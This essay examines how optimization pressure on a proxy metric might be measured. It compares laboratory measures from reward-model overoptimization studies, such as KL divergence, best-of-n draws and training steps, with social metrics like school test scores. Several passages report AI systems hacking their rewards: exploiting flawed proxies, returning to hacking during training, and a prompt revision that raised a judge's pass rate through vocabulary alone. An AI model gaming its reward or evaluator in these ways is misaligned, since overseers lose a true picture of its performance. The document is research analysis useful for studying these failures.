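# Measuring optimization pressure on a society-wide metric

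## The laboratory curve and what a society lacks to draw one

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people start to aim at it. The economist Charles Goodhart formulated it in 1975 while writing about monetary policy, saying that a statistical regularity tends to collapse "once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Later discussions have kept the idea of pressure, mostly without giving it a unit. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) sort the law into four mechanisms and say its importance depends on the "amount of power" used to raise the measure, but they give no unit for that amount. Machine learning researchers can draw the effect as a curve, with optimization on the horizontal axis and its results on the vertical one, but there is no agreed way to draw that curve for a school system or an economy.

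School test scores are a good example. *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John, Caldwell and colleagues, 2024) collects examples of the same failure from economics, ecology and neuroscience. In its education example, governments and funders want students to gain knowledge and skills, but they monitor standardized test scores and grades. Teachers and schools respond to those measures, and the familiar result is teaching to the test.

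Suppose a ministry starts to reward schools for their test scores, and someone wants to plot what happens. The vertical axis would show the gains in scores and in learning, though the data for it are hard to get. The horizontal axis should show how hard the school system is pushing to raise scores. It could measure hours of test practice, the money at stake, the number of schools in the scheme, the years since it began, or how unlikely the results would have been without it. These measures can rank countries differently. One country may have tested its pupils for ten years with almost nothing at stake, while another has tested them for only one year, in which principals lost their jobs over the results. The second country is further to the right if the axis measures the stakes, but not if it measures years.

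### Five terms

The *proxy metric* is the measured quantity that people or systems try to raise, here the test score. The *target* is what the proxy metric stands in for, here learning. *Optimization pressure*, the quantity to be measured, is how hard people or systems try to raise the proxy metric.

*Divergence* is the gap between the gain in the proxy metric and the gain in the target, with both on a common scale. The scale needs care because, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out, a proxy and its target may come in different units. For schools, one option is to express both gains in standard deviations. If scores on the rewarded test rise by 0.4 standard deviations, and the same pupils gain 0.1 on an independent test of the same material, the divergence is 0.3. (These numbers are invented.)

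In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) define *overoptimization* more narrowly, as a regime in which a higher proxy score means a strictly lower true score. The invented school example does not meet this definition because learning still went up.

Divergence can grow without limit and never turn into overoptimization. Suppose a proxy equals the target plus independent noise, and the target and noise are normally distributed with the same variance. Selecting for a high proxy score then partly selects for noise, so the target rises by half as much as the proxy. The gap keeps widening, but the target never falls. Other kinds of error can make selection harmful. In the formal model of *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), strong pressure means keeping an ever smaller top fraction of candidates by proxy score, and the outcome depends on how often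 extreme values occur. If extreme errors are rare compared with extreme values of the target, selection stays useful. If they are common enough, harder selection stops helping and can start to do harm. Whether the target falls therefore has to be established case by case.

### The experiment behind the curve

The best-known laboratory curve comes from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), which studies a standard way of training language models. People compare pairs of answers, and a "reward model" learns from their choices to predict which answer a person would prefer. Developers then train the language model, called the policy, to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The reward model's score is the proxy metric, and human preference is the target.

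Tracking the divergence in this setting would require a very large number of fresh human judgments at every point along the curve, which would be too expensive. Gao and colleagues instead replaced the human judges with a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters, whose scores they defined as the truth. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used most of those labels to train proxy models ranging from 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a policy against one proxy at a time and recorded the gold score throughout. To make the scores comparable, they set the average score of the policy before optimization to zero under every model and recalibrated the proxies against the gold model's preferences.

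They optimized the proxy score in two ways. Reinforcement learning gradually adjusts the policy towards answers with higher proxy scores. Best-of-n leaves the policy unchanged, draws n answers from it and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. They tried values of n up to 60,000. With both methods the gold score typically rose at first and later declined, and they fitted a simple formula to the results of each method.

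On the horizontal axis they put KL divergence, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. For each possible outcome, take the logarithm of its new probability divided by its old one, then average these logarithms using the new probabilities as weights. Say a model gives a long answer half the time and a short answer half the time, and after training it gives the long answer 90% of the time. The KL divergence is

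0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.37 nats,

or about 0.53 bits. (Natural logarithms give nats, and logarithms to base 2 give bits.) If training had pushed the model all the way to long answers only, the distance would be exactly one bit. Now suppose the model had started out giving long answers only 10% of the time. The same end point, 90% long answers, would then lie 1.76 nats away, almost five times as far. The trained model behaves identically in both cases, and only the starting point differs.

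Researchers still use the design. Aouad and colleagues ran a version with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) followed story-writing policies over training steps, with a 32-billion-parameter model as the gold judge. On a scale that works like chess ratings, one policy's gold rating rose to 803 and had fallen to 501 by step 460.

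### What a school system does not have

Three features of this design have no counterpart in a school system.

Laboratory researchers have a fixed starting distribution. They keep a copy of the initial policy, which defines zero on the horizontal axis, and can sample from it as often as they like. Aouad and colleagues drew 600 answers for each of 1,000 prompts. Nobody has a copy of the school system as it would have been without the test. The year before the scheme began provides only one observation of each school, and schools may already have been trying to improve other metrics that year.

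The starting point also moves. Braganza (2022), in *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution*, treats working practices like genes, with the people and organizations that do well on the proxy passing their methods on to the next generation. A teacher who trained in a school built around testing may regard test practice as ordinary teaching. A distance measured from today's habits would therefore leave out the changes testing has already made to them.

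The best-of-n experiment has one optimizer, and a researcher can change n from 10 to 1,000 while holding everything else constant, then go back to 10 and check. Pressure on school scores comes from legislators who set the stakes, principals who assign the hours, publishers who sell practice papers and parents who hire tutors. Some people also resist this pressure. The agents in Braganza's model care about the shared goal as well as about winning, which restrains the drift towards the proxy without necessarily stopping it. John and colleagues likewise hold that a proxy diverges from its goal when nothing in the system counterbalances the pressure. It is therefore unclear whether the axis should show the total pressure or what remains after subtracting the resistance, which would require measuring both in the same unit.

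The people in charge may also change the metric partway through. John and colleagues open with Hanoi in 1902, where French officials paid for dead rats to prevent plague. When the corpses piled up, they paid for tails instead, and the city extended the offer to the general public. Rats without tails soon appeared in the streets, and some residents began farming rats. Both the proxy metric and the number of people pursuing it changed during the campaign, so a single curve for Hanoi would combine at least two different experiments.

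**A cheap reading of the target.** The gold model can score any answer at any moment, at little expense. But it is a stand-in for what people want, so even the laboratory's target curve shows only the stand-in's scores. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that labels can miss what people really want, and that their set-up cannot capture this further error. Raychev and colleagues trained their gold judge to predict which of two Reddit stories had collected more votes. It agreed with the votes on 79% of held-out pairs, and they describe their main ranking as conditional on this judge rather than as a finding about quality as humans see it.

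Schools do not have even a stand-in of this kind. Braganza notes that any proxy must be produced with limited time and money, which limits the number of questions on a test and excludes outcomes that appear only years later. He also concedes that societal goals are extremely hard to define precisely, and defines them only as whatever a society agrees the system should achieve. A ministry can give a sample of pupils a second test that no school has reason to prepare for. This yields a few points on the target curve, which stay trustworthy only as long as nothing depends on the second test. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes a related shortage in an economy of AI agents. Its "measurability gap" is the difference between what agents can execute and what humans can verify. Within that gap, human checking no longer restrains behaviour that improves the metric but defeats its purpose.

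### Effort spent and results obtained

The shortage of readings is a problem for the vertical axis, and the horizontal axis is ambiguous in a way that the laboratory design happens to hide.

Imagine two school districts that raise their average score by the same amount. In one, teachers spend two hundred hours on practice papers. In the other, principals arrange for the weakest pupils to stay home on test day. The first district pushed far harder if we count hours spent, but the two pushed equally if we count the rise in scores. An *input measure* counts what people put into optimizing, such as hours, computing power or the number of agents at work. A *result measure* counts what the optimizing achieved, such as the rise in the metric or the improbability of the outcome.

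Yudkowsky (2008), in *Optimization*, drew this distinction while objecting to a proposal to rate a machine's intelligence by its memory and processing power. He quoted the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, who wanted programmers to count lines of code as "lines spent" rather than "lines produced". Yudkowsky's own method measures results by the share of all possible outcomes that would have been at least as good as the one achieved, so an optimizer that hits a one-in-a-million target has exerted about 20 bits of optimization. In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), he adds that this improbability is relative to what would happen without any optimization. Such a measure therefore needs the starting distribution that a society lacks.

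A reader who commented on that second essay proposed separate words for the two. "Power" is what an onlooker observes without knowing how the search worked. "Effort", or "pressure", depends on the searcher and is roughly the number of rounds multiplied by the resources each one uses. Laboratory researchers use the terms more loosely. Aouad and colleagues call their KL budget both "optimization effort" and "optimization pressure", although KL divergence is a property of the finished policy and therefore measures a result.

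Confusing optimization effort with the improbability of the result does little harm within a single laboratory method. In best-of-n, the number of draws is an input, and an exact formula converts it into KL divergence. In Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning runs, KL divergence rose steadily with training. Effort and KL divergence therefore increased together within each method, although KL divergence was a poor measure for comparing the two methods. No such formula converts hours of test practice into the improbability of a district's scores.

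Neither input measures nor result measures are reliable alone. Schools can spend hours on practice papers without raising scores, and an input measure would still show heavy pressure. Scores can also rise because families have become richer, and a careless result measure would then show pressure that nobody applied. Another reader of Yudkowsky objected that if one ignores the number of attempts, the "best" optimizer is usually an exhaustive search. Yudkowsky's remedy is to divide the result by the resources used, and he defines intelligence as efficient optimization.

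That remedy exposes a problem with the analogy to overfitting, a common way of applying the curve to society. A model that trains too long on a fixed sample keeps improving on the sample while it gets worse on new cases, and Gao and colleagues count this as a special case of Goodhart's law. By analogy, as a society becomes more efficient at raising test scores, learning should improve, then stall, then fall below where it would have been had nobody tried. But efficiency is a ratio, so a school that gets the same scores from half the practice hours has doubled its efficiency, and whether it now puts more pressure on scores depends on what it does with the hours it saved. Overfitting doesn't have a single axis either. Longer training can make a model steadily worse on new cases, while making the model larger can hurt at first and later help. Even the direction of the curve is therefore unclear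 until someone specifies whether "more efficient" corresponds to longer training or to a larger model.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes the most developed argument of this type. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve people reasonably well partly because they need people's labour and cooperation, and that AI could remove that need. Where these systems already reward outcomes that are bad for people, AI may also pursue those outcomes "more aggressively". They also describe AI as optimizing "with greater power" than humans and mention its "speed and efficiency", but they don't give a unit for any of these three phrases.

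They do see a measurement problem, and say that many of these systems have no external reference points against which to judge alignment. Their proposed indicators include AI's share of GDP, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems, and the split of widely consumed content between human and AI authors. These would show how much of a system AI runs but not how strongly the system is optimized, since two economies with the same AI share could be optimized for profit to very different degrees.

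The argument can hold without a unit of pressure, because a claim that more pressure makes matters worse requires only a way to tell which of two situations has more. But Kulveit and colleagues also want to locate the thresholds or tipping points beyond which human influence is "critically compromised". That is more demanding, because a threshold is a position on an axis. It would be a date if the axis were years and a percentage if the axis were AI's share of decisions, and two countries could reach the same percentage decades apart.

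## How laboratories measure optimization, and where their measures disagree

Laboratory researchers can locate such a threshold precisely, but they have not agreed on which variable to measure it against. Teams have plotted overoptimization against KL divergence, the number of draws, training steps, the proxy score, the strength of a penalty and model size. The choice affects where a curve peaks, how lopsided it looks and, in some experiments, whether the target falls at all.

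### The two formulas and their peaks

Gao and colleagues wrote their results in terms of d, the square root of the KL divergence between the starting policy and the optimized one. They took the square root because KL divergence behaves like a squared distance: for small changes, moving a probability twice as far takes about four times as much KL. For best-of-n, the gold score R follows

R = d(α − βd),

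and for reinforcement learning it follows

R = d(α − β log d).

The constant α determines the early rise, and β determines how strongly the curve bends down. The researchers estimated both from data, separately for each method and each proxy model.

The gold score peaks where the slope of the curve is zero. For best-of-n the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/(2β), where the gold score is α²/(4β). The score returns to its starting value at d = α/β, twice as far out as the peak. For reinforcement learning the slope is α − β − β log d, so the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1), where the gold score is β times that distance. The score returns to its starting value at d = e^(α/β), about 2.7 times as far out as the peak. The reinforcement learning formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, and Gao and colleagues note that it probably fails there. They tried a version without this defect, but it predicted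 the far end of the curve less accurately.

They suggest that selecting for noise in the proxy lowers α, and that β, the downward bend, comes mostly from the proxy's failures on answers unlike those it learned from. β shrinks smoothly as the proxy model gets larger.

For best-of-n, the formula that converts draws into KL divergence is

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n,

which gives about 5.9 nats for n = 1,000 and 10 nats for n = 60,000. They chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 and only then ran the experiment at 60,000, as a test of its predictions. How bold that test was depends on the axis. It used sixty times as many draws, but it reached only 30% further in d, from 2.4 to 3.2.

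### One curve on three axes

Suppose α = 1 and β = 0.25 (invented values, chosen to give round numbers). The best-of-n formulas then give the following points.

| Distance d | KL divergence (nats) | Draws n | Gain in the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | about 6 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 4 | about 147 | 1 |
| 3 | 9 | about 22,000 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 16 | about 24 million | 0 |

The curve is a symmetric hump when plotted against d. When plotted against KL divergence, it rises over the first quarter of the axis and falls over the rest. When plotted against n, it is very lopsided. If the n axis were a kilometre long, the peak would be about 6 millimetres from the left end, and the target would have lost a quarter of its gain within the first metre. It would then decline slowly over the rest of the kilometre.

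The axis also affects how much of the curve a researcher can expect to see. With 60,000 draws, the target in this example would have fallen from 1 to 0.66. Watching it return to zero would take 400 times as many draws.

Gao and colleagues found that in reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so d grows roughly in proportion to the steps. Moving from d = 2 to d = 4 therefore takes about twice as many training steps, but about 160,000 times as many draws. Anyone who claims that doubling the effort will push a metric past its peak has to specify the kind of effort.

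### When the number of draws overstates the distance

The formula for converting n draws to KL divergence, log n − (n − 1)/n, is exact only under certain conditions. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* that it is an upper bound on the true value, and that the gap between them can be arbitrarily large.

Their simplest example is a model that outputs 0 or 1 with equal probability, where the proxy prefers 1. The best of ten draws is almost always a 1, so further draws change almost nothing. The true KL divergence therefore never exceeds log 2, or about 0.69 nats, however large the number of draws, n, becomes. The formula keeps growing with n, and at n = 1,000 it gives 5.9 nats, more than eight times that limit.

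The formula is nearly right when every possible answer is rare and n is small enough that the same answer is unlikely to come up twice. If no answer has a probability above δ, the error is at most 2n(n − 1)δ. For n = 60,000, this guarantees accuracy only if each answer is much rarer than one in several billion. A paragraph of text will usually meet that condition, because each additional word makes the exact answer less probable, but a one-word answer will not. If the proxy's highest-scoring answer has a probability of one in a thousand, best-of-n cannot move the model further than log 1,000, or 6.9 nats. In the example above, this limit corresponds to a distance of about 2.6, so the curve would stop well before the target returned to zero.

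Later researchers use the formula in both ways. Wahi's *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) treats it as a bound. Aouad and colleagues, writing in the same month, use it as the scale for their best-of-n results and call it the "conventional optimization-pressure coordinate". Their largest n, 8,192 draws, corresponds to about 8 nats.

### Why KL divergence is a poor way to compare methods

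Differences between optimization methods are a larger problem than inexact KL values. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needs far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to improve the gold score and to overoptimize. They therefore warn against comparing methods by KL.

KL divergence is an imperfect measure of optimization for two reasons. First, a policy can change in ways unrelated to the reward, which increases KL without raising either score. For example, a model that switched from American to British spelling would move away from its starting point without scoring better on the proxy. Second, a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour substantially while adding very little KL.

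Wahi gives a numerical example that shows both effects. A model initially chooses between three outputs with equal probability. All three score zero on the target, but the proxy mistakenly gives the second output one point. If the probabilities change to 70%, 15% and 15%, the KL divergence is 0.280 nats and the average proxy score falls from 0.33 to 0.15. If they change to about 33%, 40% and 27%, the KL divergence is 0.013 nats, but the average proxy score rises to 0.40. The second change is about a twentieth as large by KL divergence, yet only it exploits the proxy's mistake.

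As an alternative, Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score, which both methods directly optimize. The two methods then looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning began with a larger gap between proxy and gold scores and eventually reached a higher gold score.

Measuring optimization by the proxy score brings reinforcement learning closer to best-of-n, but it separates reinforcement learning runs trained with a KL penalty from those trained without one. The penalty discourages the policy from moving far from its starting point. Gao and colleagues found that runs with and without it reached the same gold score at the same KL divergence, but the penalized runs had higher proxy scores there. The gold scores therefore fall on one curve when plotted against KL divergence, but on separate curves when plotted against the proxy score. Gao and colleagues warn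 that the penalty result may be sensitive to their training settings.

Raychev and colleagues had another problem with proxy scores. They rated their story-writing policies in a separate tournament for each proxy judge, so each judge's ratings had their own scale. A rating of 500 from one judge does not mean the same as a 500 from another, so proxy scores cannot serve as a common axis across proxies.

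KL divergence is still useful because it limits what can go wrong. Wahi shows that if the proxy's errors all lie within a range of width M, the average gap between proxy and target can grow by at most M√(KL/2). With errors between 0 and 1 and a KL divergence of 0.02 nats, the average gap can grow by at most 0.1. The bound holds for any method, provided someone measures the KL divergence.

Aouad and colleagues prove a similar limit on the benefits. In their model, where the target values of possible answers are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, a policy with a KL budget of K can raise the target by at most σ√(2K). The data behind the proxy set a second limit, which grows only with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Once the KL budget exceeds what the data can support, increasing it further brings no gain and risks overoptimization.

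These results make KL divergence useful as a safety limit, though not as a measure of how hard anyone is pushing.

### What a penalty setting controls

Some training methods have no separate proxy score to plot. Direct alignment algorithms skip the reward model and train a language model on pairs of answers, making the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested three such algorithms on summarizing Reddit posts. They used models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters and seven values of β, a constant that controls how strongly training ties the model to its starting point. (This β is unrelated to the one in Gao and colleagues' formulas.) GPT-4 judged how often each model's summaries beat those in the dataset.

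The win rate rose and then fell as the allowed KL divergence increased. Models with looser limits often did best after training on a quarter of the data, then got worse while their KL divergence kept growing. Overoptimization thus appeared without an explicit reward model and before the models had finished one pass through the data.

Rafailov and colleagues then fitted curves to these results. The reinforcement learning formula, which uses d, the square root of KL divergence, had half the error of a quadratic curve in KL divergence. But a quadratic curve in d did about as well as that formula. In this experiment, using d instead of KL divergence mattered more than the choice between the two formulas.

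Researchers choose the setting β in advance and know it exactly, but it is an imperfect measure of optimization because the same value can permit quite different amounts. With the same β, the 1-billion-parameter model moved much further from its starting point than the larger models did, and it began to overoptimize almost immediately. IPO, one of the three algorithms, generally moved less far than the other two.

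The connection between setting and distance is even looser for changes to a prompt. Developers sometimes limit how many edits an automated system may make to a model's instructions, but Wahi points out that one added line can transform a model's behaviour while a long addition may do almost nothing. In a production system he describes, one revision raised the pass rate from 23.1% to 80.0% under an automated judge, mainly by adopting the judge's preferred vocabulary. The system's job was to identify defects, and it became no more precise at doing so.

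### Pressure as the weight given to reward

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, define optimization pressure as a number between 0 and 1. They studied small simulated worlds, such as grids and branching trees, in which an agent moves around and collects rewards. Training also gives the agent a reason to behave randomly, with a strength α that the researchers control. They then set the pressure to

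λ = e^(−α).

When α is very large, λ is close to 0 and the agent acts at random. As α shrinks towards 0, λ approaches 1 and the agent follows the best policy for the proxy.

They used two versions of this set-up. In the first, maximal causal entropy, the agent earns a bonus for randomness on top of its reward. In the second, Boltzmann rationality, the agent works out the long-run value of each action and then chooses each one with probability proportional to e^(value/α), so better actions become more likely as α falls.

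Experiments across a wide range of worlds and proxies produced 30,400 data points, and the true reward dropped from its peak in 19.3% of the experiments. That figure counts any drop, however small. It also depends on which worlds and proxies the researchers sampled, so it does not estimate how often metrics fail in general. The result does show that pushing an imperfect proxy to its limit often leaves the true reward at least as high as it was at any earlier point.

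They explain the drop geometrically. Each policy corresponds to a point that records how often the agent takes each action in each situation. The possible points form a solid with flat faces, and each reward corresponds to a direction in that space. An agent that optimizes the proxy first moves straight in the proxy's direction, and the true reward rises too as long as the angle between the two rewards is less than 90 degrees. Eventually the agent reaches a face and can go no further in that direction, so it slides along the face in a direction that still raises the proxy. This new direction may lower the true reward. Each further face changes the direction again, with another risk that the true reward will fall.

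This account applies wherever the options have hard limits and the proxy is somewhat misaligned with the target, so it isn't specific to language models. A school is in a comparable position if it can't teach any more in the available hours but can still raise scores by dropping subjects that aren't on the test.

Karwowski and colleagues also used the geometry to derive a stopping rule, which requires an upper limit on the angle between proxy and target. The rule prevented every drop in their experiments, but following it meant losing an average of 10% to 44% of the reward, depending on the world.

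Although λ always lies between 0 and 1, its values are comparable as measures of pressure only when the rewards are on a fixed scale. Doubling every reward has the same effect on the agent as halving α, so after the doubling an agent at λ = 0.25 would behave like one at λ = 0.5, with no change in its abilities or training. This dependence on scale also makes λ the closest laboratory counterpart to the stakes attached to a social metric, because bonuses and dismissals make rewards larger relative to everything else that guides people's behaviour. To calculate λ for a school, though, a researcher would have to know how strong those other influences are and accept random behaviour as the zero point.

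### Pressure as the ability of the optimizer

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) treat optimization pressure as a property of the agent. They define optimization power as "the effective search space of policies" open to the agent. Nobody can measure that space directly, so they used four stand-ins: model size, number of training steps, precision of the agent's actions and quality of its observations. They tested nine flawed proxies in four simulated settings: traffic control, COVID response, blood glucose management and the Atari game Riverraid.

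Pan and colleagues mainly varied model size. As models grew, the true reward fell for five of the nine proxies. In four of those five, the fall was sudden and came with a change in behaviour, which they call a phase transition. In one traffic simulation, the agent controlled cars joining a highway. The true goal was to minimize average commuting time, but the proxy measured average speed. Smaller models merged their cars with little disruption, but larger ones stopped them on the ramp, which kept the many cars on the highway moving quickly and left the passengers on the ramp stuck.

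The researchers tried each of the other three axes in one setting, as a check:

- **Training steps, in Riverraid.** The true reward rose with the proxy at first and then fell as training continued.
- **Action precision, in traffic control.** Finer control lowered the true reward while the proxy score stayed roughly constant.
- **Observation quality, in the COVID simulation.** More testing of the population slightly lowered the true reward, again with little change in the proxy score.

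Pan and colleagues describe these three results as declines and reserve the term "phase transition" for changes in model size, so their evidence for sudden shifts comes from one of four axes. The Riverraid result conflicts with their summary of all nine proxies, which is based on model size. In that summary, what appears to be the same proxy, which underweights smooth movement, causes no fall in the true reward. An observer who varied only model size would have judged this proxy safe.

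The results for action precision and observation quality are a problem for using the proxy score as the axis. The target got worse while the proxy hardly moved, so the decline would appear on that axis as a nearly vertical line. Agents with better tools found a different way to earn the same score that was worse for the target.

Model size is no better as a general measure of optimization, because experiments disagree about the direction of its effect. Pan and colleagues found that larger models tend to do more damage. Gao and colleagues compared policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters and found that the gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. They inferred that the larger policy did not apply more optimization power to the reward model. Rafailov and colleagues found that the smallest model they tested overoptimized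 most.

Raychev and colleagues found both patterns in one study. When the proxy was a judge that wrote out its reasoning before giving a verdict, the 8-billion-parameter policy peaked around training step 130, the 4-billion one around step 320, and the two smallest near the end of the run. When the judge gave only a verdict, larger policies reached higher gold ratings.

Differences in experimental design explain part of this disagreement. Pan and colleagues' agents learned their tasks from scratch, so a larger model could discover strategies that a smaller one never found, whereas the language models began with broad abilities and a fixed starting policy. Gao and colleagues also located their peaks by KL divergence, while Raychev and colleagues used training steps. A large model that peaks at an earlier step may only have reached the same KL divergence in fewer steps. Deciding between these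 explanations would require reliable measurements of both KL divergence and training steps in the same runs.

### What recent experiments put on the axis

Most of the experiments from 2025 and 2026 count draws or training steps, which are both input measures. Researchers who select among a model's answers usually count draws. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) plots the true reward against the average number of draws and proves, under its assumptions, that the true reward has at most one peak. Its procedure for finding the best setting still requires some measurements of the true reward, because the proxy alone does not show where the peak is.

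Equal numbers of draws can also have opposite effects. In *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), increasing the number of draws in ordinary best-of-n first improved and then worsened performance on GSM8K, a set of mathematics word problems. When the researchers subtracted a penalty for answers that looked unfamiliar, performance kept improving. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) applies best-of-n to models that turn images and instructions into robot actions. The researchers fixed the number of candidates at 75 and varied selection from weak, choosing loosely among the candidates, to strong, always taking the one with the highest score.

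Studies of reinforcement learning more often count training steps, and several try to identify the step at which reward hacking, the exploitation of flaws in the reward, begins. *SimHack* (2026) defines this onset as the first step at which at least half of the sampled attempts show reward hacking. The same starting model reached this point at very different steps under different training recipes, and its initial rate of exploitation did not by itself determine the onset. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) requires both a gap between the flawed reward and a clean one and visible use of a shortcut. The researchers tried twelve pairs of cut-offs and kept the step that came up most often. The onset still varied substantially with the type of bias in the reward.

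The curve also doesn't always have a single turning point. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) describes three phases of training, in which models hack, switch to solving problems legitimately for a period, and then return to hacking. The researchers attribute the return to a shortage of legitimate reward. When they made the tasks easier, one of two models never went back to hacking, though the other still did. When they limited how many correct answers could count towards each training step, both models went back sooner. The step at which hacking returned therefore depended on how much reward the models could get legitimately, which a count of steps does not measure.

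Laboratories still use KL divergence, but it can be hard to recover after a run. Raychev and colleagues kept KL records for some of their runs, but earlier processing had smoothed the values, and some were negative, which is impossible for a true KL divergence. They therefore decline to set a safe limit from these records. The runs least constrained to stay near the starting policy reached the highest gold ratings, so moving further from it mostly helped within the range they tested.

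The measure of the true goal needs as much care as the measure of optimization. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained a model to answer yes-or-no legal questions but rewarded it only for citations, legal jargon and length. Over 476 training steps, or about 15,000 scored responses, this proxy score rose from −0.5 to 1.7. Their measure of true reward, which gave one point for a correct answer, minus one for a wrong answer and zero for no answer, stayed flat near zero. Accuracy, measured on separate questions before and after training, fell from 50% to 7.2%, mostly because the model's long responses hit the length limit before reaching a verdict. The true-reward score therefore showed no decline in performance, while the accuracy test showed a large one.

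## Bits of optimization relative to a baseline

Counting bits requires only a ranking of outcomes from worst to best and a baseline, which is the distribution of outcomes we would expect if nobody were optimizing the metric. Each measure in the previous section depends on some feature of a laboratory setup, such as a model to sample from or a penalty to adjust. Counting bits is therefore the most general proposal for the horizontal axis and, in principle, the easiest to apply to a school system.

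Yudkowsky's definition in *Measuring Optimization Power* comes to

bits(x) = −log₂ P(an outcome at least as good as x),

where P is the probability under the baseline. *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a 2023 essay comparing several such definitions, gives a small example. Someone who achieves the second best of eight equally likely outcomes has done something with a baseline probability of 2/8, which is 2 bits. The best of the eight would be 3 bits. In a best-of-n experiment, the best of 1,000 draws typically comes to 10 or 11 bits, and doubling the number of draws adds one more.

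For a social metric, the ranking of outcomes is easy to find. A ministry that rewards test scores has already announced that it prefers higher scores, whereas Yudkowsky has to explain how an observer could work out what an unfamiliar mind wants.

Outcomes score above zero on this scale even without optimization pressure. A median outcome gets 1 bit, and if outcomes are finely graded, a random draw from the baseline averages 1/ln 2, or about 1.44 bits. Schools under no pressure would average about 1.44 bits, so only the excess over that figure could count as pressure.

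Using only a ranking also discards the size of a gain. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* points out that achieving the second best of three outcomes should count for more when it is almost as good as the best than when it is barely better than the worst. *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* (2024) adds that a ranking can be too little information to compare agents whose results are uncertain. If one agent gets either the best or the third-best outcome, and another gets either the second-best or the fourth-best, the ranking and the odds are not enough in general to tell which agent did better on average.

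### Six conditions and what they leave

The obvious fix is to consider how much better one outcome is than another, as well as how they rank. A utility function does this by giving each outcome a number. Its zero and unit are arbitrary, as they are for temperature, so a good measure should not depend on the choice of scale. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* tries measuring every utility from that of the worst possible outcome. This solves the problem of scale, but adding a bad enough outcome to the set of possibilities can then make the measure arbitrarily small, even if that outcome never happens.

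A more systematic approach is to write down what the measure should do and see which formulas remain. Let p be the baseline distribution, q the distribution that someone's actions bring about, and u the utility function. Six conditions on a measure M seem reasonable:

1. Small changes in p, q or u change M only slightly.
2. Multiplying every utility by the same positive number leaves M unchanged.
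3. Adding the same number to every utility leaves M unchanged.
4. M is zero whenever average utility is the same under q as under p.
5. A higher average utility always means a higher M.
6. If q is a mixture of two distributions, M is the matching weighted average of their two values.

Only one family of measures meets all six:

M = (average utility under q − average utility under p) / s,

where s is a positive unit that may depend on p and u but not on q. The proof is short. By condition 6, M must be an average of scores attached to single outcomes. By condition 5, those scores must rank every mixture of outcomes exactly as u does, and a theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern implies that two scales which agree in this way can differ only in their zero and unit. Condition 4 then fixes the zero. The remaining conditions restrict how the unit may vary.

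The result is often described as an impossibility, because a measure that meets all six conditions is only expected utility on some chosen scale. In a school system, if the test score is the utility and s is the standard deviation of the baseline, M is the rise in the average score in standard deviations, which education researchers already report as an effect size. If M were the horizontal axis and the gain in the proxy metric were on the vertical axis, both would measure the same quantity. The proxy's curve would therefore be a straight line by construction, and only the target's curve would carry information. Gao and colleagues made a similar plot of the gold score against the proxy score.

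Yudkowsky's bits avoid this result by failing conditions 1, 4 and 5. Failing condition 5 is the most awkward. Suppose three results worth 0, 3 and 4 points are equally likely under the baseline. A school that reliably gets 3 points has achieved log₂(3/2), or 0.58 bits. A school that gets 0 half the time and 4 half the time averages fewer points (2) but more bits (0.79).

### Garrabrant's least disturbance

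Scott Garrabrant, co-author of the four-part classification of Goodhart's law, suggested a measure that gives up condition 6 and keeps the rest. It starts from a measure of disturbance, meaning how far an action moves the distribution of outcomes regardless of anyone's goals. KL divergence is one choice. The amount of optimization is then the *least* disturbance that would have produced a result at least as good:

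M = the minimum of KL(p ‖ p′) over every distribution p′ whose average utility is at least that of q.

This KL divergence runs in the opposite direction from the laboratory one and weights outcomes by their old probabilities. If half of all pupils passed a test under the baseline and 90% pass now, the measure is 0.74 bits, compared with 0.53 bits in the laboratory direction. The measure rises to 2.3 bits at a pass rate of 99% and is infinite at 100%.

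Because the measure takes a minimum, it excludes changes that don't affect the score. A district that redesigns its timetables and report cards may depart far from its old habits, but if scores stay the same, the measure doesn't count that change. Taking the minimum also resolves Wahi's three-output example, in which the larger change by KL divergence lowered the proxy score and the smaller one raised it. Garrabrant's measure gives the smaller change about 0.009 nats. An extension treats losses as negative and counts the smallest change needed to return to the starting average. It gives the larger change about −0.087 nats, so each sign matches the direction in which the score moved.

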